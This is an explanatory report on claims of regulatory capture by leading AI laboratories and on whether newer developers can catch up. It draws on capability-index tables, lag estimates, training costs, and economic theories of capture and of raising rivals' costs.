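# Regulatory capture in AI, and whether newcomers can catch up with the leading laboratories

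## What is regulatory capture, and what is claimed about AI?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. Critics accuse the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, of doing this. The heads of some of these companies have asked governments to regulate AI, and critics suspect they want rules that would keep competitors out. Others reply that these companies would stay ahead even without rules, and that the fear of losing their lead makes them careless. The dispute is hard to settle partly because it combines claims about markets, motives and safety, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

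### Capture, and how to tell it when it happens

The modern idea of regulatory capture comes from George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. He argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, but the article has become the standard reference for the idea.

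Stigler asked why the American oil industry sought import quotas rather than a cash subsidy. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. His answer was that a cash subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share of it, while the benefits of a quota can stay with existing firms. He generalized this into the hypothesis that any industry with enough political power to use the state will try to control entry. But he also observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the quota system, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil input, against 3.8 percent for the largest.

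Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the research, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), distinguishes two senses of "capture". In the broad sense, it is any process by which special interests affect what the state does. In the narrow sense, it is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that should control them. Neither sense fits the AI dispute very well. The broad one would cover all successful lobbying, even by a charity with a good case, whether or not the public lost anything. The narrow one requires a monopoly and an agency, but several companies compete at the top of AI, and much of the argument is about laws that legislators have not yet passed.

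A more usable definition comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. On their account capture has occurred when regulation, on paper or in practice, repeatedly goes the industry's way and against the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it has to do three things:

1. State what the public interest would require, in a form specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong.
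2. Show that policy moved away from that baseline and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry acted on purpose to bring the move about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

This bar is deliberately high. A firm may benefit from a rule by luck, or because a rule that serves the public also happens to suit the firm. Stigler inferred a law's purpose from its effects, but every policy makes somebody better off, so this method will nearly always find a beneficiary. Carpenter and Moss think that even the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished American airline regulator, lacks enough proof of what the industry did, though it is perhaps the best-documented case in the United States. They admit that their standard may miss some real capture, but accept this because they think false alarms are much more common. An essay in Democracy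 Journal argues that false alarms also matter because an accusation of capture can end a debate without evidence, by making one side's arguments look tainted from the start.

Carpenter and Moss also separate capture by degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of a regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced entirely. Firms can also use their influence to get rules weakened or left unenforced, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They suspect this is easier to organise than capture that creates entry barriers, because nearly every firm gains from lower costs, while an entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others. An AI company that lobbies against a safety law is therefore, in principle, as open to the charge of capture as one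 that lobbies for it.

### How a rule can hurt a rival more than oneself

A barrier to entry is a cost or rule that burdens newcomers more than established firms. An outright ban on new firms is a crude example. More subtly, a firm can support a measure that raises costs for everyone but raises them more for its competitors, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this pays. Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors who take the market price as given. Suppose a new product standard raises everybody's costs. The small firms cut their output, the price rises, and the dominant firm collects the higher price on everything it sells. It comes out ahead if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. Write A for the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, M for the rise in the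 fringe's marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), s for the dominant firm's market share, d for the elasticity of demand (the percentage fall in purchases when the price goes up by one percent) and f for the matching elasticity of the fringe's supply. The standard is then profitable for the dominant firm if

A / M < 1 / (1 + d / ((1 − s) × f)).

If the dominant firm has half the market and both elasticities equal 1, the right-hand side is one third, so the firm gains from a standard that costs it $1 a unit as long as the standard costs its rivals more than $3 a unit. If buyers are less sensitive to price, a smaller gap is enough.

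Unlike a price war, raising rivals' costs does not require the firm to lose money first in the hope of recovering it later, and it can work even if the rival stays in business. A fixed cost, such as a safety evaluation that a developer pays for once per model regardless of how many customers the model has, does not change marginal cost, but it raises average cost most for the developer with the fewest customers. Salop and Scheffman note that a large enough rise in average cost drives some small firms out of the market and deters others from entering.

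In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle drew on his time as a government economist to suggest why a legislature would go along with regulatory capture. He had joined a federal council in 1976 to review costly regulations, and was surprised to find that some of the affected industries feared he would succeed in removing them. His example was the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave a public reason for laws that also benefited the bootleggers. This could happen even if the Baptists were sincere and right about alcohol.

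### From the Senate to the autumn of 2026

Arguments about regulatory capture in AI often refer to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which the developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of word fragments in the training text and then by six, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. Several laws use training compute as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, but these thresholds become outdated quickly. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on approval rules for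 frontier AI, cites an estimate by Sevilla and Roldán that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year, or about tenfold every year and a half.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that others can run and modify it. With a closed model, customers send requests to the company's servers. The difference matters for regulation because a company can withdraw a closed model or restrict its use, but it can do neither once other people have copies of the parameters.

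The dispute took its present shape in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) discussed how to manage the risks such models pose to public safety. It cited Stigler as well as existing licensing regimes for power plants and airports. By November, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) was warning that AI companies might lobby for safety standards or limits on computing power at the expense of would-be entrants. It noted that the heads of both Google and OpenAI had asked for more regulation, and that Altman wanted the law to impose safety standards on developers who might not adopt them voluntarily. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that critics of regulation took as proof that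 outsiders could still enter the field. State legislators meanwhile introduced hundreds of AI bills. By the autumn of 2026 critics were accusing Anthropic and OpenAI by name of regulatory capture, and the dispute had spread from licences to pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of model capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

### Four claims in one argument

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours markets over regulation, has set out much of the critics' case in Yandle's terms, casting AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers. The critics' argument contains four claims.

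1. Without regulation, followers catch up. (A follower is any developer behind the leader at a given moment.)
2. Safety rules cost entrants more than leaders. (An entrant is a firm new to building advanced general-purpose models, or one returning after falling far behind.)
3. The leaders seek such rules for that reason.
4. Competition does not make AI less safe.

On whether newcomers can catch up, the R Street Institute cites research in which the technical lead passed back and forth among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind. It also cites a fall of roughly 80 percent since 2023 in the quality-adjusted price of generative AI. Others argue that a handful of firms would stay at the frontier under any legal regime, because chips, data and researchers cost so much. Some add that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable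 successors, could make the lead permanent. The changes in the lead are compatible with either view, because they show that leading companies can overtake each other but not that a newcomer can join them.

The claim about costs rests on the fixed expense of compliance. *Certified Safe*, which sets out how an approval scheme could work, reports that several analysts worry such a scheme would concentrate development in large organisations. Supporters of regulation answer that lawmakers can aim the rules at the leading companies. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) observes that only a handful of companies develop frontier systems, and argues that they can cope with regulatory uncertainty. Targeting the rules this way protects a start-up that builds a small product, but does less for one that hopes to reach the frontier, because it would then face the same rules with fewer customers to spread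 the cost over.

The critics' account of the companies' motives is plausible, and some of the companies' conduct is suggestive. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* reports that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to regulate the firms that build products on general-purpose models rather than the firms that supply the models. Lobbying to shift the burden to other firms does not fit well with the claim that leading companies ask for strict rules on frontier models to shut out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator and warns of capture, yet it says that technology companies have been remarkably unlikely in recent decades to lobby for protection against competitors. It gives at least as much weight to the risk that professions threatened by AI, such as lawyers and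 teachers, might use a regulator to protect their incomes. The simplest alternative explanation for AI companies' calls for regulation is that some of their heads believe what they say about the danger.

The R Street Institute expects competition to help make AI safer. Insurers and private certifiers would compete to vouch for AI systems, and a certifier that vouched for bad ones would lose its reputation and then its customers. The objection is that this discipline comes from customers, while some of the harm could fall on people who never bought anything. Economists call such harm a negative externality, and *From Principles to Rules* treats it as a reason to watch frontier developers closely. On this view, a close race makes the problem worse, because a rival can get ahead while a developer is testing.

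None of the four claims implies another. A rule can burden entrants even if every leading laboratory opposed it. Leaders can want a rule for selfish reasons and misjudge its effects. Followers can catch up under rules that cost them more, if the extra cost is small compared with the cost of training.

A selfish motive for supporting a rule also doesn't show that the rule is bad. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the view of Sam Peltzman, an economist who built on Stigler's theory, that rules which improve health or safety on balance may still restrict competition. His example is the American requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small ones. Even if drug companies had lobbied for that requirement purely to get rid of small competitors, patients would still need to know whether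 the drugs work. The lobbying would meet the Carpenter and Moss test for capture only if someone could also show that the rule departed from what the public interest required.

An open market is not necessarily safe. If fifteen companies can each build a model capable of helping someone make a weapon, buyers get low prices and plenty of choice, but a lapse at any of the fifteen could lead to harm. A monopoly could be careless too, because it has no rivals to lose customers to.

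Whether newcomers can catch up bears on whether the leading laboratories have a motive to seek regulatory capture. The R Street Institute argues that leaders want protection because competition is so fierce. If that is right, defenders of the laboratories who say nobody could catch them also weaken the case that the companies are plotting to shut rivals out, since a company with an unassailable lead has little to gain from a barrier. Critics who say newcomers are close behind have identified a motive, but they need separate evidence that the companies acted on it.

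## How long do the leading AI companies stay ahead?

An AI model rarely stays the best for more than two or three months, but very few companies have ever made the best one. On an index published by the research organisation Epoch AI, the top model between March 2023 and the summer of 2026 always came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In August 2026 the closest challengers were roughly four to eight months behind.

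A company can also be ahead in users or revenue without having the best model. For a time in 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the largest share of usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, although it had never topped the index. "Ahead" can also mean being one of the few companies able to build a model close to the best, whether or not the company currently leads. The critics' claim that followers catch up without regulation may be true in one of these senses and false in another.

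### The best model

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and programming. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))).

C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from models' scores. It then fixes the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025.

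OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. In July 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 later models that had taken the top spot. They held it for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days.

Those seven weeks make the race look more open than it was. In the table that Epoch AI compiled on 1 September 2026, eight of the 17 new leaders replaced a model from the same company, and that company was OpenAI every time. Counted by company, the top score changed hands nine times:

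| Company with the top score | From | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | still leading on 1 September |

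OpenAI had the top model for 1,020 of the 1,183 days before 9 June 2026, or 86 percent. If GPT-4's long first year is left out, OpenAI still led for 80 percent of the remaining days. The R Street Institute cites research that found a wider contest, in which the lead passed among five or six companies.

In eight of the nine changes, the new leader was less than three points ahead of the old one, while the uncertainty around a single recent score is often two or three points either way. Whether the latest change happened depends on the edition of the index. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In its July analysis Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.29 to 161.00, which would mean there had been only eight changes of leader. In September Fable 5 was ahead again by less than a point. The scores change because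 Epoch re-estimates the whole index when it adds models and test results.

The same three companies kept changing places in the autumn of 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon set the standard for a while, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis, passing Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then took second place (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Globaia puts Fable 5.2 at 174 on Epoch's index, more than 11 points above Fable 5's score in the September table.

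Even then, the best model depended on the task. In the results that Hindustan Times collected, Fable 5.2 beat Gemini 4 Carbon on a programming benchmark, 69.9 percent to 61.2, but Gemini 4 Carbon won on a business workflow benchmark, 53.9 to 51.4.

### How far behind the others are

A follower's lag is the time it needs to match a capability the leader has shown. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used Epoch's index to measure this lag for open-weight models. They found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found in October 2025. The average gap on the index was eight points.

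Four months is probably a low estimate of the lag. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of eight points takes nearly seven months. Some individual models in the September table also appear to lag by more than four months. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, was 5 to 6.5 months behind.

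An eight-point gap can be roughly converted into a difference in the length of tasks that models can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this length as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of that length when the index was launched. If the relation still holds, a model eight points behind the leader could handle tasks only about a third as long (2^(8/5) ≈ 3).

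Public scores may also make followers look closer than they are. Developers can tune a model to do well on familiar benchmarks without improving it as much at other work, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. To limit the related problem of developers publishing only their flattering results, Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

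Unreleased models are harder to allow for, because the index dates a capability from the day a company releases a model, and the company may have had that capability for months by then. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. The public could not use the model yet, but selected partners were already finding and fixing bugs with it, so anyone who judged Anthropic that spring by its released models would have underestimated it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

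Outsiders also had trouble testing the next generation of models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent evaluators could not test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly. They could test Fable 5, but its safeguards sent roughly 8 percent of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI has restricted GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, to approved customers. Followers may be holding models back too, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much these restrictions change the lag.

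A company can also give up part of its lead on purpose. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic, which he heads, has at many points sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. This is his account of his own company, but if it is accurate, Anthropic's observed lead is smaller than it could have been.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the essay in his newsletter thezvi, Amodei also believes the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes. In the September table, the closest Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was four to five months behind, though the caveats about tuning and unreleased models apply.

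### Customers and revenue

Having the best model does not guarantee the most customers. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied what businesses and software developers actually use. Most of their data came from OpenRouter, and they checked many of the findings against usage on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. (Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and a third has a post at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.)

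They found that the most-used model typically kept its place for only a few months. The ten most popular models in December 2025 had only 20 percent of the market four months earlier and did not exist ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of usage at some point in the year. OpenAI never did, although it had the top score on Epoch's index for most of 2025.

OpenRouter itself may be part of the explanation. The study covers access that businesses pay for by usage, and leaves out consumer products such as ChatGPT. OpenRouter also lets customers switch models without rebuilding their software, so it probably attracts people who like to switch. Market shares on OpenRouter are therefore a poor guide to the whole industry, and likely exaggerate how easily a leader loses customers.

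Some of the turnover also happened within companies. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, it mostly took usage from older Sonnet models and had little effect on competitors. Many business customers were also fairly loyal. In any given month, more than half of firms used only one model, and most of the rest gave over 90 percent of their usage to one model.

Newcomers entered this market easily but found it harder to win a large share. The number of companies and groups offering models rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. Most of the newcomers specialised in open models, while the number of closed-model developers stayed about the same. Open models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed models with the same measured intelligence. Yet they never reached 30 percent of the tokens used (the word fragments by which providers bill), and their share fell after August 2025. Demirer and colleagues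 take this as a sign that customers value something in closed models that intelligence scores do not measure.

The open models' share of revenue must be smaller still. If they supply 30 percent of the tokens at a tenth of the price, customers spend $3 on open models for every $70 they spend on closed ones, or about 4 percent of the total. The calculation is rough because customers of open and closed models don't buy the same mix of capabilities. But it suggests that a developer can come close to the frontier, attract a good deal of usage, and still earn little of the money it needs for its next model.

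A company behind the frontier can still have a business. Programmers mostly chose models close to the best available, but people who wanted translation or role-play were content with much weaker ones. When usage is ranked by the model's intelligence, even the model at the 90th percentile was well below the best. The market was also growing quickly, so a company could lose market share and still increase its sales. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that Demirer and colleagues cite, estimated that business spending on this kind of access rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025.

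### The companies trying to join the leaders

The table that Epoch AI compiled in September also tracks individual challengers. The top score rises in jumps, so a challenger's score usually falls between those of two former leaders, and the lags below are therefore ranges. The shorter lag counts from the first leader to score at least as high as the challenger, and the longer lag counts from the most recent leader that the challenger beat.

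| Company | Model | Released | Points behind the top score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.5 | 3–5 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 19.2 | 16–19 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 1.0 | 1–2 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 11.6 | 7–10 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 6.0 | 5–6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 7.3 | 6–8 |
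| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | 1–4 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | April 2026 | 12.5 | 9–10 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (August version) | August 2026 | 7.3 | 6–8 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 0.6 | 3 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 6.3 | 6–8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 6.9 | 7–10 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.2 | 4–5 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | July 2026 | 12.3 | 9–11 |

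Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all started in 2023, but their progress has differed widely. Mistral, a French company, was within a few months of the leaders by the summer of 2024 and then fell more than a year behind. xAI came closest of the four when its Grok 4 model scored 0.6 points below the top score, well within the margin of error. A year later, xAI was at least six months behind again.

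DeepSeek's R1, which critics of regulation took as proof that outsiders could enter, was close to the frontier when it appeared. The company then fell nine or ten months behind before recovering some of the ground in August 2026. It seems to have spent far less on training than xAI. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 took about a hundred times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3.2, which reached almost the same score less than five months later, though Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative. Of the four companies, only Moonshot had a clearly shorter lag with its latest model in the table than with its first.

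Meta, an established company, fell behind and has partly caught up. Its open-weight Llama 3.1 nearly matched the best closed models in July 2024, but Llama 4 was far behind in April 2025. A year later Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model, which roughly halved the gap in points. Meta has since entered the low-cost market as well. Muse Ember, which PYMNTS describes as a model for repetitive tasks, costs $0.10 per million input tokens, against $8 for Fable 5.2.

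Thinking Machines, an American start-up, is the newest company in the table. Its best-scoring model was nine to eleven months behind the frontier on release, so a new company could get within a year of it in 2026. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker that also builds language models, has no score in the table, so its lag can't be worked out the same way.

By the middle of August, Anthropic and OpenAI were clearly in front, and six other companies had their best models within about two points of one another: Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. Google's best score was slightly below Moonshot's. A few months later Google was back at the front with Gemini 4, while none of the other five had ever had the top model. Google's quick return suggests that a single month's ranking can be a poor guide to a company's longer-term position.

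### Is this a fair test of an unregulated market?

The critics' first claim was that followers catch up if governments leave the market alone. Their best example is Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, when OpenAI and Google were already well established, and had the top model by February 2024. So a newcomer can reach the top, at least if it starts early enough. None of the four companies founded in 2023 had done so by September 2026, although by then they had existed for about as long as Anthropic had when it took the lead, or slightly longer. But catching up was more expensive for them. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that the training compute of frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a company that starts two years later has to pay for training runs 16 to 25 times as large.

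The list of challengers also overstates a newcomer's chance of success, because it includes only the ones that kept going. The 2023 entries in the index include models from MosaicML, Stability AI, Baichuan, Salesforce and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, none of which has a score for any model released after May 2024. A missing score does not prove that a developer gave up, since some may have turned to specialised products and Epoch leaves out models with fewer than four benchmark results.

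Whether followers can catch up depends on whether that means matching the leader's past models or its current ones. They repeatedly reach the level the leader had reached several months earlier, but by then the leader has usually moved ahead. A persistent lag of about half a year still lets most customers get cheap and capable models, but it leaves the same few companies in control of the most capable ones.

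Regulation's part in this is also hard to judge. The United States had few binding rules for frontier models in these years, but its export controls limited the chips that Chinese companies could buy. Several Chinese companies were nevertheless among the closest followers. No AI industry with the same technology and money operated under strict licensing, so it is hard to tell whether compulsory licences from 2023 would have lengthened the typical lag from six months, perhaps to a year, or left it unchanged. The record does count against the stronger versions of both views, because the leading group kept its place through more than three years of light regulation, while half a dozen other companies stayed within eight months of it despite its advantages.

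A rule that delayed only the challenger by three months could have kept the old leader in front in most of the nine changes of leading company. The top score rises by 14 points a year, or 3.5 points in three months, and in eight of the nine changes the new leader won by less than three points. Delaying every company by three months would have left their order unchanged.

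## What lets a newcomer catch up, and what stops it?

Matching last year's best AI model gets cheaper every year, but matching this year's best gets more expensive. Followers can use better methods and published models, and can copy the leading companies, which still benefit from their chips, customers and money. This helps explain why half a dozen companies could stay within eight months of the leaders, but none of the challengers founded in 2023 had taken the lead by September 2026.

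### The cost of the first model

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024, a revision of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*) divides the cost of a general-purpose model into three parts. Training the model is a large fixed cost, adapting it to each area of use is a smaller fixed cost, and running it for customers costs relatively little per request. A developer with more customers can spread the training cost over more sales, which economists call economies of scale. It also has economies of scope, because one model can edit text, check code and plan holidays without a separate training run for each.

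These economies matter more when prices are low. In late 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, many observers thought that the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. OpenAI was charging about $1 per 100,000 tokens for text from GPT-4o. If a developer earned 10 cents above its running costs per 100,000 tokens, it would have to sell 130 trillion tokens to recover $130 million, the estimated compute cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. A newcomer with a tenth of the customers would need ten times as long, and by then competitors would probably have released several better models.

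The final training run also uses only a small part of a developer's research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A follower that already knows which methods work can skip some of these experiments, which is one of the main advantages of coming second.

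Korinek and Vipra report that the compute used in frontier models grew 4.1-fold a year over 15 years, and spending on it grew 3.09-fold a year. If costs keep rising like this, a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. In the extreme, it becomes a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether the investment needed or the expected profits will grow faster.

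Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing around threefold a year, but note that outside investment still pays for most of their spending. A newcomer therefore has to convince investors well before it has many customers. xAI did so, and its Grok-2 model ranked third on a popular leaderboard within 17 months of the company's founding. Korinek and Vipra take this as evidence that the frontier is open to anyone willing to spend enough. That openness is rather limited, since few founders can raise money as easily as xAI's Elon Musk.

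By 2026 the sums were much larger. American companies had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI development and computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips was growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, even a newcomer that doubled its chips every year would have seen its share of the total shrink by about 40 percent annually.

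### Chips, data and staff

A newcomer with money still needs a chip supplier. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98 percent of the market for the graphics chips used in data centres. Google avoids some of this dependence by designing its own chips, an example of vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production. Vertical integration can lower prices, because each separate company in a supply chain would otherwise add its own profit margin. But it can hurt newcomers if the company that rents them computers also sells a competing model.

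The large technology companies have often helped newcomers, however. Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested in Anthropic. Microsoft and Nvidia invested in Mistral, and Alibaba and Tencent invested in Moonshot. A cloud company without a leading model of its own has good reason to fund another developer, especially one that will spend much of the money on the cloud company's computers. Newcomers then need such backers to remain available. When OpenAI raised money in October 2024, it insisted that its investors, including Nvidia, not invest in its rivals.

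Some newcomers gave up their independence. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, and paid the start-up $650 million in a licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising investment costs played an important role in these deals.

Data gives established companies another advantage, though its size is hard to estimate. Google can train on material from YouTube, and xAI on posts from X. Newcomers without such a platform rely more on the open web, which has become less open. Korinek and Vipra cite a survey that found 79 percent of American news sites blocked the programs OpenAI uses to collect text. Companies that had collected their data earlier presumably kept it. But developers who are short of data can also generate it artificially, which requires more compute.

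Skilled staff can carry knowledge from a leading company to a new one, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. But researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute and strong colleagues, so, as Korinek and Vipra observe, new entrants often have to pay a premium to attract staff from the market leaders. Researchers can also move from a newcomer to an established company, as in the Inflection deal.

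### Why old capabilities get cheaper

By November 2024, about 20 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, 16 developers had built models that beat the original GPT-4 on the leaderboard Korinek and Vipra used. The original model's performance was a fixed target, and better training methods had made it easier to reach.

Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and measure it by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it with the statistical method behind Epoch's index. They assumed that

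C = k × ln(F) + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models within a generation share the same training recipe and differ mainly in size. They then calculated how fast b had risen among the most capable models. It rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

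The result depends heavily on k. The estimated annual fall in compute needs is fourfold with the value from Llama 2 and twentyfold with the value from Llama 3.1. If extra compute does little for capability, better methods must explain more of the improvement.

MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, the paper finds the models that reached it with record-low compute and measures how quickly that record falls. The compute needed falls by a factor of 60 a year on a weighted average across levels, and by a factor of 16 at the median.

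| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work cited by Cunningham and colleagues | Initial training only | 3-fold |
| Other work cited by Cunningham and colleagues | All stages of training | 3.5- to 10-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues | The models with the best methods | 9-fold (range 3 to 40) |
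| MIRI | The most compute-efficient models | 16- to 60-fold |
| MIRI | Forecast for the following year | 20-fold (80 percent interval 2 to 200) |

If a model took $100 million of compute to train last year, matching it now would cost about $17 million if efficiency improved sixfold over the year, but under $2 million if it improved sixtyfold. MIRI's approach is closer to a newcomer's situation, since a newcomer wants the cheapest way to reach a known level. But the cheapest models may owe some of their efficiency to training on a stronger model's output, which is why Ho and colleagues excluded such models.

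A newcomer may not be able to use all this progress. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, most AI companies shared their research quite freely, but competition has since made them more secretive. Epoch AI says that much of the improvement may come from better data rather than better algorithms, and a company can't reproduce a data set just by reading about it. Some evidence also suggests that efficiency improves faster for the largest models, which would favour the companies with the most compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale.

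In a polemical paper, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) concludes that large-scale training no longer gives anyone a lasting advantage. His main example is DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost under $6 million to train. He credits the low cost partly to a design that uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters at a time, and partly to arithmetic with fewer digits. Public technical reports describe both methods.

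The gap between DeepSeek's cost and the leaders' is smaller if the reported figure covers only the final training run. If DeepSeek used ten times as much compute on research as on that run, as OpenAI apparently did, it would have spent closer to $60 million, before salaries. That is still much less than the leaders spend, so Grogan's example shows that a skilled team can approach the frontier cheaply. It is weaker evidence that the team can stay there, since DeepSeek had fallen nine or ten months behind by April 2026.

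### Turning compute into months

A simple calculation shows how a shortage of compute becomes a lag. The growth rates here are only an illustration. Suppose the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective. The leader's effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, then grows fifteenfold a year. If R is the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's, the follower's lag in years is

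lag = ln(R) / ln(15).

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods lags by ln(10) / ln(15) = 0.85 years, or about ten months. If its methods are also a year out of date, R rises from 10 to 30 and the lag grows to 15 months. So keeping methods secret for a year would add about five months to the leader's advantage.

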